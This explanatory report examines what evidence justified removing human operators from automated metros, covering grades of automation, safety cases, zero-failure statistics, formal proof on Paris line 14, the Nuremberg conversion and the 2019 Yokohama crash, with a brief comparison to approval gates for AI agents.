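# What evidence has justified removing human operators from automated systems

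## What an operator does, and what it means to remove one

An operator is a person who drives an automated system, supervises it or approves its actions while it works. Some systems that used to have an operator now run without one. Some metro trains carry passengers with no staff aboard, some taxis drive through cities with no one in the front seat, and airliners fly with two people in the cockpit where there used to be three. Companies have also begun to let AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by acting in software or in the world, take some actions before a person has looked at them. In each case, somebody decided that the system was safe enough without the operator. This report covers what evidence justified that decision, who judged the evidence, what went wrong later, and whether the operator came back.

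Railways have the longest record of removing operators, and they did it in stages. Automated metros date from 1981. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), reports 2,279 km of metro line that needed no staff on its trains at the end of 2023. These lines made up 11% of all metro length and were spread across 60 cities, up from 13 in 2000. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* summarises a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that gives a lower figure for the same year, 1,686 km. That is close to UITP's figure of 1,720 km for 2021, so the study may have used older data.

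China alone has since added more than 1,000 km. Its urban rail association, CAMET, counted 891 km of unattended line at the end of 2023. CAMET's half-yearly bulletin, *2026年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), gives 1,925 km for 30 June 2026. Adding that growth to the 2023 world total gives about 3,300 km, if the two associations count in the same way. New lines elsewhere, such as the six in Riyadh, raise the total further. The newer total in RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, "exceeding 2,300 km", is too low because it includes only 1,000 km for China in 2025.

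The Effective Transit Alliance, a New York advocacy group, calculates in *No Need to Wait* that automated lines made up 73% of the new rapid transit lines on fully separated track in 2025. In the United States, by contrast, almost every mass transit system still requires an operator on board, according to Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026).

### The five grades of automation

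IEC 62267, the international standard for automated urban trains, sorts them into Grades of Automation (GoA) by whether staff or the system is responsible for each basic function of running a train. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail safety regulator, reprints the list of functions in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), and the table below condenses it. "Staff" means that staff are responsible for the function, though they may have equipment to help them.

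| Function | GoA0: on sight | GoA1: non-automated | GoA2: semi-automated | GoA3: driverless | GoA4: unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure a safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
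| Avoid hitting obstacles and people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Work the doors, prevent injuries at the platform edge, check that it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Put the train into and out of service, watch its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or control-centre staff |

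One cell in the table differs from the regulator's version. The Office of Rail and Road assigns acceleration and braking to staff at GoA2, which is almost certainly a mistake, because automatic driving between stations is what distinguishes GoA2 from GoA1. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body, describes a GoA2 train as one that drives and stops automatically, with a driver in the cab who starts it, checks that the track ahead is clear and takes over when something fails.

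From left to right, the system first takes over setting routes and spacing trains, which a driver could never see well from the cab, and then controlling speed and handling the train. Somebody still sits at the front and looks out until GoA3, where this is no longer required. A member of staff rides along, perhaps working the doors, and can take control in an emergency, but the system has to keep the train from hitting things and people. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, roughly fits this grade.

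Watching the track is manageable for a machine on a metro because the builders can put the line in a tunnel or on a viaduct and install doors along the platform edge. The task is harder on an ordinary railway with level crossings. For main lines, Europe's Rail had to specify two components beyond those of GoA2, one to emulate the driver's perception and one to emulate the driver's response to incidents. Its demonstration on a real railway used one pilot train on a section of a Czech line.

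At GoA4, the train needs no staff aboard. Mao and Bao (2026), in *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁*, describe trains in Tianjin that power up, leave the depot, run, stop and operate their doors unaided. On one line in Wuhan, the trains also drive themselves to the washing plant at the end of the day.

Emergencies are the exception, because the last cell of the table assigns them to the system, to people in a control centre, or to both. A controller answers the passenger who presses the alarm, checks the camera picture and decides what the train does next. Under British guidance, a train that has stopped for an obstacle should wait for an authorised person to clear it. The unattended train therefore still has an operator of a kind, but one who sits some kilometres away, may look after many trains at once and cannot walk through the carriage. RATP Dev, which runs such metros and has a commercial interest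 in the point, describes the work as shifting to control-centre supervision, maintenance and cybersecurity.

A grade of automation describes how a line is run, which may be below what its equipment can do. The Office of Rail and Road notes that the Docklands trains could technically run at GoA4. Removing the last person is therefore a separate decision from buying equipment that can run without one.

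### The system that drives and the system that protects

Two separate systems share the driver's work. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates and brakes the train and stops it at stations. Automatic train protection (ATP) is a safety system that keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits, whether a person or ATO is driving.

When a train approaches a platform where another train is standing, ATO should slow it down. If ATO fails and keeps the power on, ATP, which independently calculates how far and how fast the train may go, applies the brakes. But if the equipment that detects trains loses the one at the platform, ATP treats the track as clear, and a working ATO can drive the approaching train into the standing one.

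A fault in the train protection system killed nine people near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., in 2009. Fortune reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, blamed a maintenance problem in the automatic signalling that separates trains. Randy Clarke, who heads the city's transit authority, says the fault had nothing to do with the system that drives the trains. The authority still switched off automatic driving, and restored it only in the past two years.

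Engineers in other industries make the same division. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, starts from hazardous equipment and its control system, then requires separate safety-related systems (or other measures) to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, as *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* explains. This is useful because the heaviest burden of proof falls on a system with a narrow job. Railways also tend to install that system early. ATP already protects the train at GoA1, while a person drives, so by the time a railway considers removing its drivers, ATP has often been protecting against their mistakes for years.

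### Approval gates

The operator of an AI agent usually approves its actions rather than driving it. An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to allow its next action. An agent that writes software might read files and draft code freely, but show the person what it is about to do and wait for approval before it deletes a database or sends an email. Whoever sets up the agent chooses which actions need approval, which can be all of them or none. The closest railway equivalent is the GoA2 driver who has to start the train at each station. Removing the operator here means letting the agent act without waiting for approval, even if somebody reads the log afterwards or can halt the agent from elsewhere, as a controller can halt a train.

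### What the replacement has to match

Railways usually use an equivalence test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The Office of Rail and Road wants the outcome to be "at least as good as that achieved by a system with human drivers" and signallers. It applies this test to the digital system as a whole and, in slightly different words, to the functions that pass from people to machines.

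A train line can be safer overall and still perform one of the operator's functions less safely. For example, new platform doors might prevent many deaths while the lack of staff aboard slows evacuation and causes a few. British guidance is closer to the stricter test, which judges each function separately, in at least this case, since it calls for evacuation plans as effective as having staff on the train.

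Either way, somebody has to find out what the old operator did, and a job description will not be enough. A task analysis lists everything the operator does for safety, including unwritten duties, and what will do each one afterwards. The function table is a start, and the Office of Rail and Road adds things that drivers do more or less by being there, such as noticing a track defect or severe weather, or responding to how passengers behave. These are easy to leave off the list because no equipment on the old train did them and accident statistics do not include accidents that drivers prevented by paying attention.

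When the replacement for any of these duties fails, the outcome depends largely on whether the system has a safe state, a condition it can fall back to. For a train this is normally a stop with the brakes on, but an airliner over the ocean cannot stop. Even for a train, stopping immediately is not always safest. A burning train is better off at a station than halfway through a tunnel, and when a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, under British guidance, controllers bring the train to the next suitable stopping point.

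A safety case brings these pieces together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that unattended trains on a particular line, with platform doors and a certain number of controllers, are at least as safe as trains with drivers. The rest of the case sets out the hazards, the measures against each, and the tests, analyses and operating records that support those measures. If the railway later doubles the number of trains per controller, the use has changed and someone has to make the argument again.

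The people who write a safety case generally want the system to go into service, so an independent assessor, a qualified body separate from both the builder and the operating company, checks the case. Permission to run is a further step that the engineering standards do not settle. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, addresses assessors and safety authorities but defines no approval process for the authorities to apply, according to BSI's *Railway application communication signalling and processing system safety related electronic systems*.

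### How much a clean record proves

A safety case often includes a run of trials with no failures. If the number of trials, n, is large, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Suppose a train makes 600 test stops and never misses the platform. If the true chance of a miss is p, the chance of 600 clean stops is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%, so 0.5% is the upper bound. The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

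The true rate may be far below that bound. The engineers can conclude only that a rate above 0.5% would have produced a run with no misses less than one time in twenty. On a line with 2,000 stops a day, a rate of 0.5% would still mean ten missed platforms daily. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real service, so six hundred stops on dry rails are poor evidence of how reliably trains will stop on wet rails.

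Two records seldom cover the same exposure, meaning the amount of operation (stops, hours, miles or actions), so comparing them takes another step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trains with drivers had 8 collisions in 4 million hours and unattended trains have had none in 1 million. At the rate for trains with drivers, we would expect 2 collisions in 1 million hours. If collisions occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing none when you expect λ is e^(−λ). Here that is e^(−2), or 0.135, so unattended trains that were exactly as dangerous as trains with drivers would still have no collisions in 1 million hours about one time in seven.

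That is weak evidence of an improvement. With 1.5 million collision-free hours, the expected number of collisions at the old rate would be 3, the same 3 as in the first rule, and the chance of seeing none would drop to 5%. The calculation also slightly overstates the evidence because it treats the old rate as exactly known, when it is estimated from only eight collisions. A bigger problem in practice is that unattended trains tend to run on new lines with platform doors, while trains with drivers tend to run on old lines without them, so a difference between their records may have little to do with the drivers.

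Engineers design railway signalling for failure rates so low that neither calculation helps much before a system opens. They set a tolerable rate for each hazard and divide it among the functions that guard against that hazard. They then convert each function's share into a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that determines how rigorous the design and checking must be. *Railway applications*, a European technical report that is no longer in force, describes the procedure. SIL 4, the top level and the usual one for ATP, corresponds to a tolerable hazard rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 100 million to 1 billion hours.

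If each hour counts as a trial, the 3/n rule requires 300 million hours without a dangerous failure to support the looser end of that range. This is about 34,000 years for a single unit, or 34 years for a thousand units running continuously. The stricter end takes ten times as long.

For hardware that fails at random, engineers can calculate a failure rate from the known reliability of the parts. Software does not wear out, and its dangerous faults are design mistakes that are present from the first day but cause failures only in certain circumstances. The standards therefore prescribe how to specify, write and check SIL 4 software. The belief that software made this way matches the hourly rates began as the opinion of the experts who drafted the standards. Engineers can test that opinion against the service record of installed units, allowing for gaps in the data, but only after many units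 have run for a long time. The first railway to replace a driver with software has no such record, so it has to argue from how its engineers built the software or from a mathematical proof about the code.

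## Paris and Nuremberg: proof of the software and a list of the driver's tasks

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, relied on mathematical proof of the software for line 14, which opened without drivers on 15 October 1998. The line then had seven stations, and its 19 trains could run 85 seconds apart. RATP later removed the drivers from line 1, the city's oldest, while keeping it open to passengers. To do this, it needed a list of everything the drivers did as well as software it could trust. Nuremberg finished converting a line almost three years before Paris did, under German rules that put part of such a list into law.

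### Proving the software of line 14

RATP's first safety software was SACEM (1988), which supervises the speed of trains with drivers on the suburban line RER A. Pelhate (2001), in *B*, a set of slides from RATP's safety software workshop, recalls that the specification was ambiguous and that nobody could be certain the tests were sufficient. Engineers rewrote the specification in mathematical notation and tried to prove that the software met it. They found about 20 errors in the design or the code, and SACEM entered service a year late. Pelhate does not say how many of the errors were dangerous, but they are still the best evidence from Paris that proof can find errors the ordinary process misses.

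Matra Transport International, the supplier for line 14, made proof part of developing the safety software from the start. It used the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical description of the software and turn it into code in small steps, proving each step.

They begin with a specification in ordinary language and rewrite it as an "abstract machine". The machine has data, a property that the data must always have (the invariant), and operations that change the data. A much simplified machine for keeping trains apart might record which section of track each train occupies. Its invariant would be that no two trains occupy the same section. Its only operation would move a train into section s, and only if s is empty.

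A tool then generates proof obligations, which are statements that have to be true if the design is right. For an operation S with precondition P and invariant I, the main one is

I ∧ P ⇒ [S]I

where [S]I is whatever must hold before S runs for I to hold afterwards. In the example, it amounts to this: if no two trains share a section now, and s is empty, then no two trains will share a section after one of them moves into s. That is true and easy to prove. If an engineer forgets the condition that s is empty, the statement becomes false, because another train may already be there. The proof fails, and the engineer can see which condition is missing.

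The abstract machine specifies what the software must do but not how. Engineers then refine it, in one or more steps, into something closer to a program. For example, the record of occupied sections might become a table with a true or false entry for each section. Each refinement creates new obligations. In this example, the engineers must show that the table always agrees with the original record and that the new operation does only what the old one allowed. The last version uses only features found in programming languages, and a generator translates it into Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems.

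Pelhate counted about 115,000 lines of B in the 1,150 components of line 14's safety core, and 86,000 lines of Ada that the generator produced from them. There were 27,800 proof obligations, roughly one for every four lines of B. Automatic provers can handle many such obligations, and people guide an interactive prover through the rest.

Matra's engineers reported that nobody found a bug in the proved software afterwards, either in testing or in early service. That is remarkable for a program of this size, but Matra wrote the program and was selling the method's results to other railways. Pelhate, speaking for the customer, is more restrained, crediting the method with high-quality software at about the cost of conventional development and with lighter validation. His diagrams of the two processes show that B replaces the tests of individual software units with a check of the proof work but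 keeps the tests of the assembled system.

### Guarding against faults in the hardware

A proof about code does not cover the chip that runs it, where electrical interference or a failing part can change a bit. Line 14 therefore runs its safety software on coded processors, which store each number in a form that exposes corruption. A simplified version multiplies every value by 97 and adds a signature, a small number specific to the variable. If x is 5 and has signature 11, the processor stores 97 × 5 + 11 = 496. If y is 7 and has signature 20, it stores 699. Their sum is 1,195, which is 97 × 12 + 31. The answer is 12, and the remainder, 31, equals the sum of the two signatures, as it should if no bit was corrupted.

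Suppose a fault flips one bit and turns 1,195 into 1,187. The remainder is now 23. If the processor fetches the wrong variable, the remainder contains the wrong signature. A separate device compares each remainder with the expected one and cuts off the outputs if they differ, which makes the train brake. About one randomly corrupted value in 97 would still pass this simplified check, so real systems use a number far larger than 97. They also add a time stamp to catch values left over from an earlier cycle.

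Coding thus deals with random hardware faults, and proof with design mistakes.

### What the proof leaves out

The proofs begin with the first mathematical version, which a person wrote from a document in ordinary language. If that document assumes that the brakes always grip as they do on dry rails, the train will brake too late on wet ones, even though all 27,800 obligations have been proved. Changing the software after the line opens requires new proofs for every part the change affects.

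In 2001, the method applied only to sequential code that ran without interruption. According to Pelhate, it did not cover timing or the underlying system software. Engineers had to check these, and the interfaces between proved and unproved code, by other means.

The proof did not cover passengers. A theorem that two trains never share a section does not protect someone who falls off the platform, so line 14 relied on platform doors, cameras and intercoms. Engineers also cannot prove anything about a hazard that nobody wrote down, like those that designers missed in Osaka and Yokohama. The list of hazards was fairly short for line 14, a new line with straight platforms and no drivers to replace, but line 1 was a harder case.

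### What the driver of line 1 did

Line 1 opened in 1900 and is the busiest in Paris. RATP chose it for conversion partly because its equipment was due for replacement. Churchill (2012) reports in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* that people on the track and blocked train doors caused 72% of the line's delays, and that platform doors would reduce these delays. RATP expected automation to increase peak-hour capacity by about 10% and cut costs per car-kilometre by 30%, according to Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues (2012) in *Automation of Paris’ oldest metro line*.

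RATP's board approved the project in April 2004, and STIF, the authority that organises transport in the Paris region, did so in December. RATP would design, finance and operate the automated line, and recover the extra investment from operating savings until 2039. It therefore stood to gain from the conclusion that drivers were unnecessary. Churchill directed the project and Fourtune worked for RATP, so their accounts are good sources for what the engineers did, but should carry less weight on how well the project went.

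RATP required the system to be "better than the train driver in all fields", which, as Fourtune and colleagues point out, implies a complete analysis of the driver's safety tasks. The usual equivalence test requires only an outcome at least as good as before. Under RATP's version, platform doors that saved many lives could not make up for a worse response to a trapped passenger. But this test depends on a complete list of the driver's duties, because nobody will compare the system with the driver on a duty that nobody has noticed.

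Such an analysis can reveal dangers like those at the curved stations, where a straight train leaves a gap at the platform edge that a passenger can fall into. Adding platform doors created another danger, since a passenger might be caught between the closed train doors and the closed platform doors as the train was about to leave. Churchill writes that on a conventional line the driver watches for both dangers.

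RATP used several devices to replace the driver's glance along the platform:

- Against falls, it fitted a step with rubber teeth 20 cm below the platform edge. The train can brush against the teeth without damage.
- Where the space between the two sets of doors was larger than a reference value, it put an emergency bar on the track side, which unlocks the platform doors.
- At the ends of the Bastille platforms, where some gaps were very large, it added laser sensors to detect a person.

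The lasers check for a trapped person, as the driver did, but the bar works only if the trapped person finds and pushes it, which a small child or somebody who has fainted might not do. RATP presumably judged this acceptable where the space was small enough, but Churchill does not give the reference value or the reasoning behind it. The overseeing authorities demanded a station-specific safety analysis for Bastille, which has tight curves at both ends and a large height difference along the platform.

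Fourtune and colleagues say that the project solved more than 165 risks. They name only a few, and some of those came from the conversion itself. A driver might have to walk through the depot area to reach a train while automatic trains were moving there. Staff also worried that a train would set off on its own before it had passed its last safety tests, a fear called "mad train syndrom" in the slides. The count is good evidence that the engineers searched thoroughly, but it doesn't show how many risks they missed. An outsider would need the full list to judge that.

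The drivers knew most about the unwritten duties and had the most to lose by helping. RATP began talking to staff and unions in 2002 and signed a first agreement in July 2004. On 19 December 2007 it signed two more with union representatives, one on how the line and its stations would be organised and one on drivers' jobs. Operating staff took part at each stage of the project, and some former operating staff joined the management team. According to Fourtune and colleagues, RATP would go ahead only once it had solved the social issues. They present the staff's involvement mainly as a matter of labour relations, but it probably also improved the safety work, because a task analysis depends on people being willing to describe what they do.

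### From drivers to no drivers without closing the line

RATP first installed platform doors on line 1 while drivers still ran every train. It had tried three types of door, all 1.5 metres high, on line 13 in 2006. The first doors in a working line 1 station went in at Bérault in March 2009, and the last at Bastille in April 2011, so passengers and staff had months or years to get used to them before any train ran without a driver.

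Line 1's automatic driving system came largely from line 14, which by then had carried passengers for 13 years. RATP added one function to deal with poor grip on the open-air part of line 1 and another to let automatic trains start or finish service anywhere along the line, neither of which line 14 had needed. Line 14's record was useful evidence for the shared functions, but it provided almost no evidence for the two new ones or for the curved platforms. Because line 1 was available for only a few hours each night, RATP did the main tests of moving trains at a railway test centre in Valenciennes, and the manufacturers built test benches in their factories.

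The first automatic trains entered service on 3 November 2011. They shared the line with trains that still had drivers, and by March 2012 made up 22 of the 50 trains. Drivers had to walk near moving trains at the ends of the line, so RATP reserved some tracks there for automatic trains and marked red zones, where staff could not walk, and green zones, where they could. It changed these arrangements as the share of automatic trains grew. The last trains with drivers left the line in December 2012, as planned. RATP has since converted line 4 as well.

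Mixed running let RATP add automatic trains gradually, while it still had drivers and trains to fall back on. It also created hazards that neither an ordinary line nor a fully automatic one would have, and the railway had to manage them for about 13 months.

### Nuremberg: two kinds of train on one track

Nuremberg planned from the start for mixed running, with automatic trains and trains with drivers sharing track. To save money, the city routed its new line, U3, through the existing U2 tunnel in the centre. According to KOINNO's *Prüfung und Beschaffung einer vollautomatischen U-Bahn durch die VAG Verkehrs-Aktiengesellschaft Nürnberg*, a case study for the German economics ministry, trains on the shared section would have to run two minutes apart or less, which only automatic operation made possible. Siemens, which built the system, gives intervals of 200 seconds with drivers, 150 with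 mixed running and 100 with full automation. So VAG, the city-owned operator, planned to open U3 with automatic trains, run them between U2 trains with drivers, and then convert U2.

This choice affected the safety equipment. According to Railway Technology, VAG did without platform doors because fitting them would have disrupted service and because drivers on U2 could not reliably line up the train doors with them. Sensors monitor the track at the platforms instead. If someone falls in, the sensors trigger an emergency stop and alert the control centre, which has a camera view. Unlike Paris, which tried to keep people off the track, Nuremberg leaves it accessible and depends on the train stopping in time. The sensors can also mistake birds or other harmless things for people, especially outdoors, and U1, which runs partly above ground, still has drivers.

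German regulations already contain part of the task analysis. Schnieder (2018), in *Hochautomatisierte Systeme im Nahverkehr und ihre Inbetriebnahme*, a guide to approval by a safety assessor, describes the rules for metros. A driverless train must be unable to start until its doors have closed, and must brake to a standstill by itself if it derails. Passengers must be able to speak to a staffed control point, and the operator must have procedures for getting them out of a stranded train promptly. Each requirement replaces something a driver would have noticed or done. Because the list is national, a company cannot leave out an item that is expensive to replace. But the list is too general to include a problem like the gap at Bastille, so it works better as a minimum than as a substitute for studying a particular line.

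### What the German authority required

Schnieder describes approval as a series of steps. The technical supervisory authority checks the plans before construction. Engineers then verify that the installed equipment matches the plans, run a single train at night, and then run several trains at once. There may also be a trial operation that resembles real service except that the trains carry no passengers. Permission to carry passengers comes after that.

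VAG followed a similar path, taking about three years from the night runs of 2005 to the first passengers. Schwarz (2005), in *Aus SMARAGT wird RUBIN*, reports months of night runs on the new system during 2005, with opening due in 2006. In March 2006, Metro Magazine reported that Siemens had asked for another 12 to 15 months to develop and test it. Railway Gazette's *Rubin project loses momentum* later gave early 2008 as the expected opening. Railway Technology attributes most of the delay to the train control system. Railway Gazette's *Driverless operations start in Nürnberg* records that the authority gave permission to carry passengers on 30 April 2008 and that VAG ran the first trains on 4 May. Regular service began on 15 June.

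*U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around* (Müller, 2009), written by VAG's then managing director, describes the testing of U2. From August 2008, automatic trains ran the length of the line between 1 and 4 a.m. on up to five nights a week, with VAG operators aboard to intervene if necessary. Experts examined everything relevant to safety and gave their statements to the authority, which was to decide after VAG had run a six-week trial operation. U3 had gone through the same procedure. The experts examined the complete system last, after the tests, so their judgement did not rest on the design documents alone.

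Night running was useful for finding faults, such as a train that received wrong information at some point on the line or failed to couple to another. It took up at most 15 hours a week, which is far too little to show that the accident rate was very low.

### How much the first months of U3 proved

Müller reports that after U3 opened, its trains made 67,750 runs and 575,800 station stops between 15 June and 31 December 2008, with 99% availability. But service staff were aboard every train, and still were when Müller wrote in March 2009. Schwarz says that VAG retrained about 85 former drivers and workshop employees for this work. They mostly helped passengers, but could also drive a stranded train away.

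Those staff helped produce that record. The software sometimes failed to register that a door had closed, which keeps a train at the platform, and Müller says that staff could usually deal with door problems before passengers noticed. Controllers occasionally had to set a route by hand when the system failed to. Neither fault sounds dangerous, since the train waits in a safe state, but in both cases people did work that the automation was supposed to do. The 2008 figures are therefore good evidence for driverless trains with staff aboard and weaker evidence for trains without staff.

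Müller gives no count of injuries. If there were none, the 95% upper bound on the rate, by the 3/n rule, would be about one injury in 192,000 stops. U3 made about 2,900 stops a day, so those 200 days without an injury would still be compatible with a rate of about one every two months.

Mixed running might have produced better evidence than the usual comparison of new lines with old ones. For about 20 months in Nuremberg, automatic trains and trains with drivers shared 3.5 km of track and stopped at the same platforms. Müller says that the automatic trains were more reliable, but that two kinds of operation are much harder to handle than one, because a late U2 train could hold up U3. He does not compare accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that 20 months would probably have been too short to compare them, but minor door injuries or emergency stops might have been frequent enough.

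The first driverless U2 trains carried passengers on 28 September 2009. Railway Gazette reported that four of the line's eight trains were then automatic, and VAG converted the rest by 2 January 2010. VAG has not gone back to using drivers, and a map by the think tank Agora Verkehrswende still lists both lines at GoA4 in 2026. The research organisation Fraunhofer describes VAG's experience as very positive and says control-centre staff watch the trains and can intervene.

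The authority still had a role after the conversion. According to BahnInfo (2011), when VAG bought another type of train, it planned to take the trains over from the manufacturer only after the authority had approved them for passengers. They first had to complete a three-stage proving period without passengers. These newer trains can run automatically or with a driver. VAG wanted them so that it could move trains between lines and keep fewer in reserve, but they would also make it easier to bring back drivers if necessary.

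## Osaka and Yokohama: crashes without a driver, and the return of crews

Trains without staff aboard crashed into the end of the track in Osaka in 1993 and in Yokohama in 2019. Both cities put people back on the trains and later took them off again. The Yokohama accident is much better documented, because the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traced it to a single wire.

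Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line runs small rubber-tyred trains on 10.8 km of elevated concrete track. It opened on 5 July 1989 and carried about 53,000 passengers a day before the accident, according to the City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドラインの列車事故について* (2019). Drivers operated the trains at first. From 1992 the trains ran automatically with crew aboard, and from 1994 they ran without crew.

On the evening of 1 June 2019, a train at the Shin-Sugita terminus set off in the wrong direction. It ran about 24 m and hit the buffer at 25 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

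### How the train came to run backwards

Two wires told the train's motors which way to turn. A voltage on the F wire meant outbound, away from Shin-Sugita, and a voltage on the R wire meant inbound, towards it. Ishida and Yamamoto (2022), in *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, set out how the motor controller, the device that drives the motors, interpreted the four possible combinations:

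| F wire | R wire | Direction of the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | Same as last time |
| 100 V | 0 V | Outbound |
| 0 V | 100 V | Inbound |
| 100 V | 100 V | None: the train stops |

The F wire ran through a cramped equipment room in the first car, in a bundle that rested on the edge of a stainless steel plate. The wire had probably touched the plate since the manufacturer built the train in 2013. It was a lightweight type with insulation 0.4 mm thick, and vibration slowly wore through the insulation. The spot was hard to see once the car was complete. At its monthly inspection 11 days before the accident, the company recorded the wiring as good.

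The bare wire touched the steel, shorted and broke on an outbound trip less than an hour before the crash. Both wires were now dead, so the motor controller kept the last direction, outbound, which was correct. When the train turned round at the far end of the line, the R wire came on as it should, and the train ran back to Shin-Sugita normally. There it had to turn outbound again. The R wire went off but the F wire could not come on, so the motor controller kept the last direction, which was now inbound, towards the buffer.

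A circuit breaker with a lower rating could have prevented the crash. The short circuit sent about 65 A through a breaker rated at 15 A, but for only 0.27 seconds, too briefly to trip it. The breaker was rated that high because it also supplied the motor controllers. The Board calculated that a 5 A breaker serving only the direction wires would very likely have tripped, and the emergency brake would then have kept the train where it was.

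### Why nothing stopped it

The station's ATO equipment was supposed to confirm the train's direction before departure. At 20:14:40 it sent the command "outbound". A second later the train returned the signal "outbound", and the station equipment cleared it to depart. But the returned signal came from a different pair of wires, which set which end of the train counted as the front, and those wires were intact.

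The designers originally planned for the train to report the state of the F and R wires. They changed this because of a minor feature that let a train creep back automatically after overshooting its stopping point. Creeping back swapped F and R without changing the front end, and the station equipment would have treated the swap as an error. The line's older trains reported the front-end wires, so the new ones did the same.

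Once the train was moving, the ATP should have detected that it was running backward. The ATP compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction given by the F and R wires, and applied the emergency brake if they disagreed for more than a second at speeds between 3 and 20 km/h. Both wires were dead, so the system had no direction to compare with the wheels' rotation and did not apply the brake.

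The ATP also received a speed limit from the track through an antenna at the front of the train. The front was now trailing, over track with a limit of 40 km/h, and the train never exceeded 25 km/h. The last stretch of track carried a signal to stop trains that overran the platform. The antenna was 24.586 m from that stretch, but the other end of the train was 24.5 m from the buffer, so the train crashed with the antenna still 86 mm short of the signal.

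The impact briefly jolted a side door open, which finally triggered the emergency brake. The event recorder shows that the motors kept pulling for a few tenths of a second after the train hit the buffer.

### Proven parts in a new combination

Safety engineers like components with a long service record, and the Yokohama train had many of them. The motor controller's memory was a standard feature that its maker also supplied for ordinary trains with drivers. It did no harm on those trains because the command to apply power could reach the motors only if a direction command was present, so a train with a broken direction wire did not move.

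The line's older unattended trains, the 1000 series, sent power and direction commands along separate wires. They had no memory, so they too stayed still if the direction wire broke. The 2000 series, which entered service in 2011, combined the older trains' separate wires with the memory used in ordinary trains. Each feature had been safe on the trains that originally used it, but together they allowed a train to apply power with no valid direction.

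By 2011 the line had run unattended for about 17 years, but that record was no evidence about this hazard because the older trains could not fail in this way. A longer trial of the new trains would hardly have helped either, since the accident train ran about 522,000 km with the wire rubbing against the plate.

The companies involved could have found the problem on paper, but each assumed that another had dealt with it:

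- The maker of the motor controller assumed that the surrounding circuit would check the direction before sending power.
- The vehicle manufacturer thought that the memory mattered only in braking. It also thought that the ATP would catch any unintended backward movement.
- The maker of the ATP equipment regarded its backward-running detector as a secondary function, meant for trains that roll back when starting uphill.
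- The operating company thought that the vehicle manufacturer was responsible for the whole train. The manufacturer thought that each device maker was responsible for the safety of its own device.

These misunderstandings went uncorrected through 32 design review meetings and another 31 with the device makers. The participants considered broken wires in some circuits but not in this one, and the manufacturer's own safety examination ended with "no finding". The manufacturer had never designed this kind of train before, and the company had never replaced its fleet. The manufacturer also said that device makers had withheld some details as trade secrets.

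The governor of Kanagawa Prefecture approved the design in December 2009, two months after the company applied and six months before the last design review. The Board does not say what evidence the governor saw, but it could not have included the result of the completed review.

The Japan Transport Safety Board thought that the companies should have done a systematic hazard analysis, which it said was uncommon for trains built for Japanese railways. One method, failure mode and effects analysis, examines what would happen if each part failed. Another, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident such as a collision and works back to its possible causes. Either method could have drawn attention to the F wire. The motor controller's specification included the first row of the table but did not cover what would happen if a power command arrived in that state. Somebody would still have had to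 read the specification alongside the circuit diagram, and no company had clearly taken on that job.

The other six Japanese companies with driverless trains had already avoided the problem. After the accident, the transport ministry (MLIT) asked them to check their systems. Its interim report, *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2019), shows that none of their trains would have moved with both direction wires dead, and that the trains compared several sources of information about direction before setting off. Yokohama's designers could therefore have found a safe solution at any of the six, but the approval process did not require them to look at other companies' systems.

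### Would a driver have stopped the train?

The railway journalist Kiyoshi Umehara told Japan Forward, whose article grape Japan republished, that a driver would have noticed the problem at once and quickly stopped the train. The timings support this. At a steady acceleration, a train takes about 7 seconds to reach 25 km/h over 24.5 m, and the recorder shows that the crash came about 8 seconds after the start. If the emergency brake slows the train as quickly as the motors speed it up, a driver would have had to brake by the halfway point, about 5 seconds after the start, to stop in time. The buffer could absorb an impact at up to 10 km/h, which would have allowed slightly longer.

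Five seconds is enough time for an alert driver looking out of the front window to see that the train is moving the wrong way and react. A driver who was reading a message or expected a small backward correction might have taken too long, and the brakes also need a moment to work. Still, most drivers would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

The Board reasons similarly. It expects the crew of a staffed train to notice backward running and make an emergency stop, but on an unattended train the system has to do both. The designers had reused a backward-running detector suited to trains with drivers and added nothing to do the rest of the driver's job. A task analysis like the one in Paris might have caught this if it had listed noticing backward running as one of the driver's tasks.

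A driver is not necessarily the best safeguard against this fault. Ryozo Kawashima, a railway analyst quoted in the same article, wanted an emergency brake that acts automatically when a train runs backwards. Such a brake could reliably act within a second or two. On an ordinary train with the same broken wire, the circuit would have prevented any movement without the driver having to notice anything.

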